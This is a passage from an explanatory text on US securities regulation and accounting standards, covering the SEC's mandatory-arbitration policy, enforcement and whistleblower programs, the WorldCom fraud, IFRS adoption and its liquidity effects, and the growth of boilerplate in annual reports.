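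On September 17, 2025, the SEC reversed its position on companies that require investors to arbitrate, in *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers With Certain Mandatory Arbitration*. The statement relies on the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, which generally makes courts enforce agreements to arbitrate. The Supreme Court refused to enforce one against a brokerage customer in 1953, but it enforced such agreements in 1987 and 1989. In 2013 it enforced a clause against merchants whose individual claims would cost more to pursue than they could recover. The SEC concluded that nothing in the securities laws overrides these decisions. It reasoned that because Congress passed the 1933 and 1934 Acts before federal courts allowed modern class actions, Congress must have thought individual suits adequate.

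The SEC conceded that an arbitration clause might remove some investors' incentive to sue. It did not endorse such clauses or decide whether any is enforceable. Enforceability is a harder question than the earlier cases suggest, because a brokerage customer signs a contract, while someone who buys shares on an exchange signs nothing with the company. The agency issued the policy without asking for public comment. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that many investors would not sue at all if they could not share legal costs, and that companies could keep alleged misconduct hidden, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Hands Victory to IPO Issuers Who Want to Avoid Class-Action Lawsuits* (2025). Because arbitration is usually private, outsiders would lose the evidence that comes out in court as well as the deterrent effect of lawsuits.

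Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, had already moved the other way. It amended its law in 2025 to require companies to leave at least one Delaware court open to shareholders' claims. Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* says this effectively rules out mandatory arbitration, but the SEC said only that the amendment "may prohibit" mandatory arbitration clauses for securities claims. A court could also decide that the federal arbitration law overrides Delaware's.

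SpaceX, a Texas corporation, tested the new policy when it raised $75 billion in June 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026) describes the company's bylaws. Most shareholder disputes must go to the Texas Business Court, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if a final judgment holds that it does not belong in that court. State courts can hear section 11 claims but not claims under the 1934 Act, so a Rule 10b-5 claim would probably end up in arbitration. The bylaws also ban class actions in every forum, which may matter more than the arbitration clause. Courts have rarely ruled on such a ban when it is not tied to an arbitration agreement.

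Few companies have adopted shareholder arbitration clauses. Chief Investment Officer's *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, an opinion piece from October 2026, counts more than 330 public offerings in the policy's first year, of which only SpaceX's included one. Companies may fear investors' reaction, or may be waiting to see whether courts will uphold the clause. Arbitration could also backfire. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports lawyers' warnings that SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate cases. If 10,000 shareholders each claimed $1,000 and each case cost the company $3,000 in fees, it would spend $30 million fighting claims worth $10 million.

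The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock nevertheless expect some states to permit the clauses to attract companies. They propose that Delaware allow the clauses too, but only in a company's charter, which directors cannot change without a shareholder vote (Legal Theory Blog, *Kahan & Rock on Delaware's Newest Dilemma*, 2026). That would protect a public company's existing shareholders, but buyers in a new offering would get no vote, because the founders and early investors would have approved the charter before the public could buy.

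## Enforcing through public agencies, personal certification and whistleblowers

An arbitration clause binds a company's shareholders but not the government. The SEC can also punish a company for leaving a required item out of its annual report altogether, an omission for which investors generally cannot sue under Rule 10b-5. The SEC does not have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money by it, and its staff can demand documents and testimony before accusing anyone.

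### What the SEC can do that shareholders cannot

The SEC does much of its work without accusing anyone. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires SEC staff to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. A reviewer who notices that sales rose 5% while customers' unpaid bills rose 40% might write to ask why, and the company then has to explain the figures or change them. The SEC later publishes the letters and replies, so other companies can see what the staff object to. But reviewers start from what the company filed, so they may not question false figures that are consistent with each other.

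If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, the SEC can issue a stop order, after which the company cannot lawfully sell the securities. The SEC seldom needs to, because its staff can delay an offering by not declaring the statement effective.

Once shares are trading, the SEC can suspend trading for up to ten business days or revoke the registration of a company that has stopped filing. An exchange can delist a company that files late, usually after giving it some months to catch up. Managers fear these measures, but shareholders suffer most, because they lose the market for their shares and still do not get the accounts. Shareholders also bear the cost of fines on the company, as they do with class-action settlements.

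Other penalties fall on individuals. A court can bar someone from serving as an officer or director of any public company, and the SEC (2026) obtained 119 such bars in the fiscal year ending September 2025. The agency cannot send anyone to prison, so it refers the worst cases to the Justice Department. Prosecutors must prove a willful violation beyond reasonable doubt, and the maximum sentence under the 1934 Act is 20 years.

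Since 1977 public companies have had to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls. The SEC can bring a civil case over a breach without showing that anyone meant to deceive investors, which makes bad record-keeping much easier to prove than fraud.

### Signing for the accounts

Chief executives accused of fraud used to say that they had left the accounting to others. Since 2002, section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign a certification with every annual and quarterly report. Both must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the company's controls and confirm that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any serious weakness in those controls and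 any fraud by managers, however small.

Section 906 requires a second, shorter certification that carries criminal penalties. An executive who signs it knowing that the report does not comply with the law faces up to a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison. If the violation is willful, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. Separately, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make both executives repay a year's bonuses and profits on share sales, even if the misconduct was someone else's.

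Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial over a false certification. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. An executive's signature proves that he took responsibility for the accounts, but not that he knew they were false.

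The certifications may do more good inside companies. Before signing, a chief executive often asks the head of each division to sign for that division's figures, which leaves a record of who vouched for what. Investors' views of the signatures are harder to establish. In the summer of 2002 the SEC ordered the chiefs of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, and Utpal Bhattacharya and two colleagues found that share prices hardly reacted. Beverly Hirtle studied only the banking companies in that group and found that prices rose when executives certified early, and rose more at banks that outsiders found hard to understand.

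### How WorldCom's auditors found the entries

WorldCom, a long-distance telephone company, paid other telephone companies to carry its customers' calls. These "line costs" were operating costs, and WorldCom should have deducted them from profit at once. From early 2001, finance chief Scott Sullivan had his staff move part of these costs into asset accounts after each quarter ended. They moved $771 million in the first quarter of 2001 and about $3.9 billion over five quarters. Reported line costs stayed at about 42% of revenue, although the true figure was above 50%, and WorldCom reported profits instead of losses.

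In May 2002 WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, were reviewing its capital spending when they found large sums labeled "prepaid capacity" that nobody could properly explain. One of the auditors, Gene Morse, had obtained access to the full computerized ledger and traced the sums from account to account back to the line costs. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the review until later in the year. She went instead to the chairman of the audit committee, and the company's controller admitted to her that he had no support for the entries. WorldCom announced the error on June 25 and filed for bankruptcy in July. Sullivan was sentenced to five years in prison and the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, to 25.

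WorldCom's quarterly report showed one total for line costs and another for capital spending, and both looked plausible. The fraud was visible only in the individual transfers between them, which staff posted after the quarter closed and without an invoice. Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor, asked for access to the ledger that recorded these transfers. WorldCom refused, according to the inquiry its board later commissioned, and Andersen did not tell the audit committee.

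Being inside the company was not enough to expose the entries, though. Several accountants had made them, knew they were wrong and told no outsider for more than a year. Cooper's department reported to Sullivan day to day, and she could bypass him only because it also reported to the audit committee.

### Who finds fraud, and how much nobody finds

WorldCom is not an unusual case. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined who brought alleged frauds at large American companies to light. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, the media and auditors 14% each, and the SEC only 6%. The final version, published in 2010, put the shares at 17% for employees, 13% for the media, 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC.

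The SEC uncovers only a small share of frauds itself, but it is still useful because it often investigates and punishes those that others have found. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds uncovered by people with an explicit mandate to look for them rose from 35% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to slightly more than half afterward.

Employees usually know most about a fraud, but they have good reasons to keep quiet. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said he had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen his job change significantly. Money seems to encourage employees to come forward. American law has long let people who expose fraud against the government keep part of what it recovers, and this matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills.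 Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Reputation was a weak incentive except for journalists, who gained from breaking big stories.

All these figures cover only frauds that were detected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 to estimate how many were not. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to scrutinize what Andersen had approved.

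Suppose a fraction *F* of companies are committing fraud, whoever audits them. In normal times a fraud comes to light with probability *d*, and at a former Andersen client with the higher probability *a*. Researchers can observe only the frauds that come to light, which are *dF* of ordinary companies and *aF* of former Andersen clients. Dividing one by the other removes the unknown *F*:

*dF* / *aF* = *d* / *a*.

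Since *a* cannot be more than 1, *d* cannot be more than this ratio. If 20 frauds come to light per thousand ordinary companies and 60 per thousand former Andersen clients, people detect at most a third of frauds in normal times. If the new auditors caught only 80% of the frauds, Andersen's clients had 75 per thousand, and the normal detection rate is 20 out of 75, or 27%.

Dyck and colleagues concluded that only about a third of frauds come to light, and that about 10% of large listed companies are committing securities fraud in an average year. The detection rate ranged from 29% to 52% depending on how they measured misconduct, and their definition of fraud included unproven allegations. The method also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Suppose Andersen's clients had 90 frauds per thousand, all of them exposed, and other companies had 60, of which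 20 were exposed. The method would divide 20 by 90 and estimate a detection rate of 22%, when the true rate for other companies was a third. Dyck and colleagues controlled for industry and region, which reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it.

### Paying and protecting informants

In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act extended whistleblower rewards to securities cases. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), someone who volunteers original information that leads to a successful case, with sanctions above $1 million, receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Reporting the problem inside the company can increase the award, while waiting too long to report or having taken part in the misconduct reduces it. If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, a whistleblower to whom neither reduction applies normally receives the full 30%.

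Suppose a court orders a company to pay $15 million and the SEC collects $8 million. The informant would normally get $2.4 million. If the company has no money left, the informant gets nothing, however useful he was. In one case from September 2025, the informant had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but the SEC paid him nothing because it had collected nothing.

The SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). In fiscal 2025, it awarded about $60 million to 48 people. Smoak, who writes for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, still thinks the agency has become stingier, and the 2026 total is well below the $255 million awarded in fiscal 2024.

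Few people who report to the SEC receive a whistleblower award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, though two people sent some 12,000 of them. It denied awards to 275 people that year, more than five times as many as it paid. Only 11% of the tips were mainly about companies' disclosures and accounts, while more than half concerned market manipulation or fraudulent offerings.

The law also protects informants from retaliation, but the strength of that protection depends on whom they told. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an employee of a public company who loses his job for reporting suspected fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency can seek reinstatement and back pay, but he must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. The Dodd-Frank Act gives him years to act and lets him go straight to court for double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018),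 the Supreme Court held that this stronger protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who went to the audit committee first, as Cooper did, would not have that protection. A worker earning $100,000 who was unemployed for two years could claim $200,000 in back pay under the first law and $400,000 under the second. A cautious lawyer will therefore advise him to write to the SEC before he tells his boss.

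### Legal powers and actual staff

In a 2006 paper, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer compared 49 countries to find out whether public agencies or private lawsuits do more for investors. They asked lawyers in each country about the rules for selling new shares, then scored the country on how much companies had to disclose, how easily investors could recover losses, and what the market supervisor could do, such as demand documents or stop a sale. Countries with stronger disclosure and liability rules had larger and more active stock markets, while the supervisor's powers made little difference.

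Howell Jackson and Mark Roe objected in 2009 that formal powers achieve little without people to use them. They measured each agency's staff relative to the population and its budget relative to the economy. Suppose two countries of 10 million people give their supervisors identical powers, but one supervisor has 200 staff and the other has 10. La Porta and colleagues would score them the same, while Jackson and Roe would count 20 staff per million people in the first country and 1 in the second. Measured this way, public enforcement was associated with stronger markets about as consistently as disclosure rules were, and more consistently than private liability was.

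The two papers therefore disagree mostly because they measured different things. Jackson and Roe's comparison is also somewhat uneven, because they measured the agencies by their resources but private liability by the rules on paper, and a country can have generous liability rules but courts so slow that nobody sues. Neither paper can show what caused what. The large stock market could have come first and led to a large regulator, since it produces fees that pay for one and its many investors may demand one.

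### What a company loses when it is caught

Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin measured how much of the punishment for false accounts comes from the law, using 585 companies that the SEC pursued between 1978 and 2002. Fines and settlements averaged $23.5 million per company, which was small compared with the fall in share value.

Karpoff and colleagues found that for every dollar by which false accounts had inflated a company's value, the company lost that dollar when the truth came out and about $3.08 more. Legal penalties explained 36 cents of the extra loss, and they attributed the other $2.71 or so to lost reputation. For example, a company worth $1 billion whose false accounts had inflated its value to $1.1 billion would lose $408 million in value, leaving it worth $692 million. The correction would account for $100 million of the loss, legal penalties for $36 million and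 lost reputation for about $271 million.

Reputational loss here means the loss a company suffers because customers, suppliers and lenders no longer trust it and deal with it on worse terms. It is inferred by subtracting the other parts from the total loss, so it also includes the effect of anything else investors learned at the same time, such as that the managers were incompetent.

The managers suffered too. In a companion study of 2,206 people the authorities held responsible, the same researchers found that 93% had lost their jobs by the time the case ended, and 28% faced criminal charges.

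The state cannot leave punishment to the market. Someone first has to establish publicly that the accounts were false, and an SEC case often does this. Companies also suffer reputational losses only when they harm people who can take their business elsewhere. Karpoff and two other colleagues found in 2005 that companies caught breaking environmental laws lost roughly as much share value as their legal penalties cost them, with no clear additional loss from damaged reputation. Most people living near a polluting factory are not its customers, so legal penalties have to provide nearly all the deterrence for that kind of harm.

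### The fall in SEC cases

The SEC's legal powers have changed little since 2024, but it is using them much less. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) compares three fiscal years.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions | 583 | 456 | 348 |
| Money ordered | $8.2 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Money ordered, as adjusted | Not given | $2.7 billion | $860 million |
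| Returned to investors | $345 million | $262 million | $731 million |

The adjusted figures leave out sums that defendants had already satisfied in other cases. For 2025 they also leave out the judgments from an old $8 billion Ponzi scheme, which had made that year look like a record. A post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the 456 actions of fiscal 2025 as the fewest in at least 20 years. Of those, 84 were routine cases against companies behind on their filings.

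Cases against public companies fell furthest. *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reports that Cornerstone Research and New York University counted 16 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2026, down from 56 a year earlier. Eight of the 16 involved companies' reports and disclosures, compared with 39% of the 56, which would be about 22. Investors, by comparison, filed 121 class actions in the first half of 2026. The SEC also brought 68% fewer accounting and auditing actions in 2025 than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Actions Against Accounting and Auditing Firms and PCAOB Enforcement Activity Fall*.

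The agency's leaders say they are choosing better cases. In its results for 2025, the SEC complained that earlier commissioners had chased headlines and volume. It pointed to 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022 against firms that had failed to keep employees' messages, and said those cases had identified no direct harm to investors. It said fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results. The SEC (2026) also stressed that two-thirds of its standalone cases in fiscal 2026 charged at least one individual, and that it had returned money to more than 250,000 investors.

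Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to the SEC's chairman that the agency had "largely abdicated" its duties. She noted that it had averaged 765 enforcement actions a year from 2015 to 2024, and that its enforcement division had lost nearly 20% of its staff. She also argued that investors need protection from more than fraud, because reporting and audit rules give them accurate information. The division's director, Margaret Ryan, had resigned in March after just over six months in the job. Ryan gave no reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Enforcement Chief Resigns After Six Months in Key Job* (2026), but Warren cited news reports that Ryan's superiors had obstructed cases involving the president's circle.

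The money returned to investors does not settle the argument, because it often comes from cases that an earlier leadership brought. The timing of the cases is more informative. According to Warren's letter, 200 of the 456 actions in fiscal 2025 came in its first three months, under the previous chairman. The other nine months averaged about 28 actions a month, and the 348 actions in fiscal 2026 average 29 a month. So the pace dropped when the leadership changed and has been flat since. For public companies, it has risen slightly from almost nothing. NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* reports that 93% of the 2025 actions came before the change, which leaves about four for the rest of that year.

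Smaller penalties could also weaken the incentive to report fraud. The median settlement with a public company or subsidiary in fiscal 2026 was $1 million, and informants can receive an award only if sanctions exceed about that amount. WilmerHale expects the division to become more active, partly because a new office will use AI to spot anomalies and review documents faster. If fraud cases take about two years to build, those the current leadership started in 2025 should begin to appear in the fiscal 2027 figures.

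## Applying one set of standards across countries

The SEC can demand GAAP accounts from American companies, but an investor choosing between an American carmaker and a German one needs comparable figures from both, and for most of the twentieth century these didn't exist. When Daimler-Benz listed in New York in 1993, it had to show what its profit would be under GAAP, a process called *reconciliation*. Its profit of DM 615 million that year under German rules became a loss of more than DM 1.8 billion under GAAP.

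### How the international standards spread

Accountants' associations from Europe, North America, Japan and Australia founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973. Its members served part-time, and its early standards often allowed several methods so that every country could agree. In 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) replaced it. The new board had mostly full-time members and answered to the trustees of a separate foundation, much like the FASB. The IASB writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS).

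The IASB is a private body and cannot make any company follow IFRS, so the standards spread only where governments required or allowed them. A 2002 European Union regulation required most listed companies to use IFRS in their group accounts from 2005. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) notes that the regulation also required member states to ensure compliance but let each decide how. Australia, Hong Kong and South Africa switched at about the same time, and Canada and South Korea followed in 2011. More than 140 countries and territories now require IFRS for all or most listed companies. Japan lets companies choose IFRS, China has its own standards modeled on IFRS, and the United States still requires GAAP from American companies.

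### The attempt to merge with GAAP

In September 2002 the FASB and the IASB met in Norwalk, Connecticut, and agreed to work toward removing the differences between their standards. The SEC rewarded the effort in 2007 by letting foreign companies file IFRS accounts without reconciling them to GAAP. A year later it published a plan that could have required American companies to switch to IFRS from 2014.

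In July 2012 SEC staff published a final report on bringing IFRS, the IASB's standards, into American financial reporting, but they made no recommendation, and the SEC never voted on the question. The staff had found little support for simply adopting the standards. Switching would be expensive, especially for small companies, and many American laws and loan contracts refer to GAAP. The staff also worried that countries applied IFRS unevenly and that the IASB relied partly on donations from the large audit firms.

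The boards did issue nearly identical standards on one topic, revenue, in 2014. Suppose a phone company charges $1,200 for a handset and two years of service, which it would sell separately for $400 and $1,200. The handset accounts for a quarter of the $1,600 total, so under either standard the company records $300 of revenue when it delivers the phone and the other $900 over the two years.

The boards agreed on how to show leases on the balance sheet but not on how to count them in profit. The earlier machine lease has payments of 22.5 a year for five years and a recorded debt of 89.8. GAAP spreads the cost evenly over the five years. IFRS treats the lease as a purchase on credit, so the company writes off a fifth of the 89.8 each year and separately deducts 8% interest on what it still owes. Here is the first year for a company that earns 30 before lease costs.

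| | GAAP | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before lease costs | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Lease cost deducted from operating profit | 22.5 | 18.0 |
| Operating profit | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Interest on the lease | None shown | 7.2 |
| Profit before tax | 7.5 | 4.8 |

The IFRS company looks 60% more profitable on one line and 36% less profitable on another, though the machine and the payments are the same. By the fifth year the interest has shrunk, and the company's profit before tax is 10.4, compared with 7.5 under GAAP. An analyst who knows this can adjust for it, but a computer program that ranks companies by operating profit probably won't.

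Accounting Today's *SEC aims to renew global coordination of accounting, auditing standards* lists credit losses, hedging and insurance among the other subjects on which the boards diverged. On credit losses, suppose a bank makes five-year loans and expects to lose $5 million on them each year. Ignoring interest, GAAP requires it to deduct the full $25 million when it lends, while IFRS at first requires it to deduct only the $5 million from defaults expected within twelve months.

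### European pressure on the board

The European Union has to approve each international accounting standard before it becomes law there, and it can leave parts out. It first left parts out in November 2004, when it approved the standard on financial instruments. French banks had fought the standard, and President Jacques Chirac had complained about it to the European Commission.

One of the two omitted passages concerned bank deposits. Customers can withdraw them at any time but usually leave them for years, so banks treat them as long-term funding and buy derivatives to balance the interest-rate risk. If rates rise, the derivatives might lose 10 while the cheap deposits become worth about 10 more to the bank. Under the IASB's standard, the bank reported the loss but not the gain. The European version, the *carve-out*, lets the bank offset the two. The other passage allowed companies to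 record their own debts at market value, and the European Union accepted it in 2005 after the IASB narrowed it. The deposit carve-out remains, though few banks use it. The SEC's 2007 decision covers only accounts that follow the IASB's own version.

In October 2008, as bond prices collapsed, European finance ministers demanded that their banks be allowed to stop recording some assets at market prices, as American banks already could in rare circumstances. The European Commission was ready to exclude more of the standard from EU law if the IASB refused. On October 13 the IASB gave way without asking for public comment, and the European Union approved the change two days later.

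Banks could backdate the change to July 1. Suppose a bond held for trading was worth 95 on that date and 80 at the end of September. Without the change, the bank would have had to deduct 15 from its profit for the quarter. With it, the bank could move the bond to another category as of July 1 and keep the value at 95 unless it expected the borrower to default. Deutsche Bank used the amendment to avoid more than €800 million of write-downs and reported a profit for the quarter.

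The FASB eased its rules on bank losses six months later, under similar threats from Congress. But the FASB wrote standards for one country, whereas the European Union's threats changed the accounts of banks in every country that used IFRS.

### Separating the standards from their enforcement

The IASB has no inspectors and cannot punish anyone, so each country decides how strictly to enforce IFRS. That mattered when researchers tried to find out whether adopting IFRS had helped investors.

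Researchers mostly looked at *liquidity*, meaning how cheaply investors can trade a share. A dealer who fears that the other side knows more than he does will leave a wider gap between his buying and selling prices, so better accounts should narrow it. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting Around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) covers more than 3,100 companies, across 26 countries, that had to adopt IFRS. Relative to companies not yet using IFRS, their gap narrowed by 0.12 percentage points, about 6% of its usual level. On a share with a 2% gap, someone who bought $10,000 worth and immediately sold it would lose $188 instead of $200. Two other measures of liquidity improved by 3% to 4%. The gains appeared only in countries where enforcement was fairly strict and companies had good reasons to be open.

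Shares in companies that had chosen IFRS years earlier also became easier to trade when it became compulsory for everyone else, and these companies gained more than those that were switching. This is hard to explain if IFRS caused the gains. Daske and colleagues tested whether the earlier adopters benefited from having more competitors to be compared with, but the results did not support this. They warned readers not to credit the gains solely or even mainly to IFRS, because many governments had tightened enforcement at the same time.

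Christensen and colleagues investigated that suspicion using 613,752 quarterly observations of companies in 56 countries from 2001 to 2009. They surveyed securities regulators, partners at the audit firm PwC and some academics to find out when enforcement had changed. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom had made substantial changes to enforcement alongside IFRS. All five began to review companies' accounts routinely, somewhat as SEC staff do, and some created new agencies or raised penalties.

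The European Union was also introducing new rules on insider trading and other matters in those years. To separate their effects from those of the accounting change, the study compared companies whose financial years ended at different times. A company with a December year-end published its first compulsory IFRS accounts about six months before one with a June year-end, but a new insider-trading law applied to both on the same day. The timing of improvements in liquidity followed the timing of the first IFRS accounts, so the other laws were probably not responsible.

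This method can't separate the effects of IFRS and enforcement, because the enforcers were reviewing those same accounts. To separate them, Christensen and colleagues needed places where only one of the two had changed.

| | Company switched to IFRS | Company's standards did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement tightened | Liquidity rose 18% to 23% in the five countries | Liquidity also rose, both at companies in the five countries that already used IFRS and in Japan, which used its own standards |
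| Enforcement not tightened | No clear gain, in the rest of the European Union or outside it | No clear gain at companies that already used IFRS |

Liquidity also rose in Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey when they tightened enforcement, some time after adopting IFRS. The gains followed changes in enforcement and hardly depended on IFRS adoption. They were large enough to matter, with investors in an average company in the five countries saving between $350,000 and $1.5 million a year in trading costs, depending on the estimate.

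Britain fits the pattern especially well. Its old standards differed from IFRS on only one of the 21 items in an index of possible differences, so the change seems unlikely to have made British shares much easier to trade. Dutch and Norwegian standards were also close to IFRS.

### Objections to the enforcement reading

Christensen and colleagues conclude only that IFRS was probably not the main cause of the gains, although people often cite their study as proof that enforcement was. The five governments chose when to tighten enforcement, and may have improved audit rules or other things at the same time. Leuz, in *Opportunities and Challenges for Evidence-Informed Standard Setting and Regulation*, says the results do not show that another country would gain by copying those governments.

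Enforcement may also depend on having a good standard to enforce. Evidence from companies that already used IFRS cannot settle this, since they had such a standard before the enforcers arrived. Japan, which used its own standards, is better evidence, but those standards were well developed. Some companies in IFRS countries were exempt and kept their local standards, and they did not gain when enforcement tightened. Christensen and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that the new enforcers left such companies alone, but the result would also make sense if strict enforcement helped only companies using IFRS.

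In *The Liquidity Effects of IFRS Adoption*, Bonsall, Muller and Yu (2024) challenge the main finding. They suspected that averages hid liquidity gains at companies whose shares had been hardest to trade. They focused on 2005 to 2007 and used a broader measure of trading costs, because quoted prices are unreliable in emerging markets. Companies at the 90th percentile of trading costs gained about three times as much as those at the 10th. Gains also appeared in European Union countries that had not tightened enforcement, including those with weaker regulators.

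That is decent evidence that IFRS had some effect by itself. But if the standards were the cause, companies outside Europe should have gained too, and Bonsall and colleagues found only limited signs of this. So the standards may have helped the most obscure companies, while the large average gains seem to have depended on other government actions.

Leuz and Wysocki report, however, that most studies of the accounts themselves found that reported figures did not improve, or got worse, after adoption became compulsory. In Germany, reporting improved only at companies that had adopted IFRS voluntarily. A carmaker still has to estimate its warranty costs, and German and Greek managers applying the same standard will produce different estimates if they face different pressures. Leuz and Wysocki also expect reporting in countries that share a standard to diverge as each country interprets it differently.

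This evidence is little help in judging whether the standards achieved their original aim of comparability. Studies that compare one company with another largely miss a benefit that all the companies share, as was the case with studies of the 1934 Act.

### The SEC's second thoughts

American regulators have recently begun to question the exemptions they gave foreign companies. A foreign company that meets certain tests, called a *foreign private issuer*, can list in the United States without filing quarterly reports or following the SEC's rules on shareholder votes. The SEC assumed that the company's home country would regulate it properly. But the shares of many of these companies now trade almost entirely in the United States, and the Cayman Islands have become the most common place for them to incorporate. In June 2025 the SEC asked whether it should add conditions for the exemptions,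 such as a minimum amount of trading abroad or a listing on a major foreign exchange, according to Linklaters' *SEC Could Reconsider Whether Non-U.S. IFRS Issuers Must Reconcile to U.S. GAAP*.

That September the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency might review the 2007 decision itself if the IASB did not receive "full, stable funding". The IASB's parent, the IFRS Foundation, unlike the FASB, cannot levy a fee on companies. Since 2021 it has also run a second board, which writes sustainability standards. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, complained in December 2025 that most of the foundation's funding went to that board, Accounting Today reported, and one of his staff said the foundation was cutting IASB members and staff. The foundation answered that it was halfway through a two-year program to secure long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global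 Companies’ Accounting Flexibility*.

If the SEC carried out its threat to stop accepting the IASB's standards, companies such as Shell and Rio Tinto would have to pay to reconcile their accounts to GAAP again. Yet the agency is also asking for closer standards, as Hohl wants the FASB and the IASB to resume working together.

In a March 2026 speech as an SEC commissioner, *Remarks At The Institute Of International Bankers 2026 Annual Washington Conference*, Uyeda (2026) called reconciliation "a major question being considered" and shared Atkins's concern about funding. He also described a new law that makes directors and officers of foreign companies report their trades in the company's shares. The SEC exempted those from the European Union, Britain, Canada and several other countries because their own laws were similar enough. Judging foreign rules one duty at a time takes more work than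 accepting a whole system, but it lets the agency rely on a country's rules for insiders' trades without relying on all its other rules.

Torys (2026) reported in the summer that the SEC's proposals to make raising money easier for American companies left the rules for foreign companies unchanged for now. In August, the IFRS Foundation chose Steven Maijoor, a former head of the European Union's securities regulator, to chair its trustees, and Sam Woods, who had run Britain's banking regulator, to chair the IASB (Cohn (2026), in *New chairs named for IASB, IFRS Foundation*). A week later, the foundation announced plans to strengthen both the IASB and its sustainability board (Cohn (2026), in *IFRS Foundation plans overhaul*).

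## Keeping reports readable, specific and timely

A company can follow the right standards, pass its audit and still publish a report that helps nobody. The important facts may be lost among trivial ones, the wording may be so general that it would fit any company, or the news may come too late to act on. Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place or make them worse. Shorter reports can be just as vague, for example, and more frequent ones give investors more to read.

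### How annual reports doubled in length

In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence measured 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 American companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) gives a steeper rise, from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017.

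Much of the text was repetition. By 2013 the median report had almost 3,300 words in sentences that appeared more than once in the same document, up from 800. Boilerplate roughly tripled, and it made up 29% of the median report over the whole period. Dyer and colleagues counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across companies that year. About two-thirds of the text was in sentences that reused an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report. These definitions are broad, since a sentence can contain a stock phrase and still tell investors something new.

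To find out what the extra text was about, the researchers used a program that groups words by how often they appear together. Three of the 150 topics it found accounted for virtually all the growth: fair values and write-downs, internal controls, and risk factors. Each grew sharply when a new rule took effect: respectively, a FASB standard on fair value, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and a 2005 SEC requirement that companies list their main risks in the annual report. Companies' size, complexity and losses helped explain why some wrote more than others, but not why reports in general kept growing.

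Companies often wrote at length about new requirements that hardly applied to them, mostly in generic terms. They did this less with fair value disclosures, apparently because they felt freer to leave out immaterial information.

Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises caution about any single finding from such a broad study. Dyer and colleagues also did not measure whether the text was useful, and an added page about weak internal controls may be the one an investor most needs.

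### Why companies write boilerplate

Investors can sue over a missing warning but not over a report's length. Section 11 lets them sue over facts that a registration statement should have included but didn't, and the legal protection for forecasts depends partly on the warnings that come with them. Suppose a generic paragraph costs $500 in lawyers' time and reduces the chance of losing a $10 million suit by one in a thousand. It saves the company $10,000 on average, but gives readers one more paragraph to get through. Deleting an old warning is also risky, because if the danger it described then occurs, investors' lawyers will ask why the company removed the warning.

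Specific warnings can also help competitors. "We depend on a limited number of suppliers" is true of thousands of companies. An investor learns far more from "One factory in Taiwan makes 80% of our processors, and our contract ends in June 2027," but so does a rival that wants the factory's capacity.

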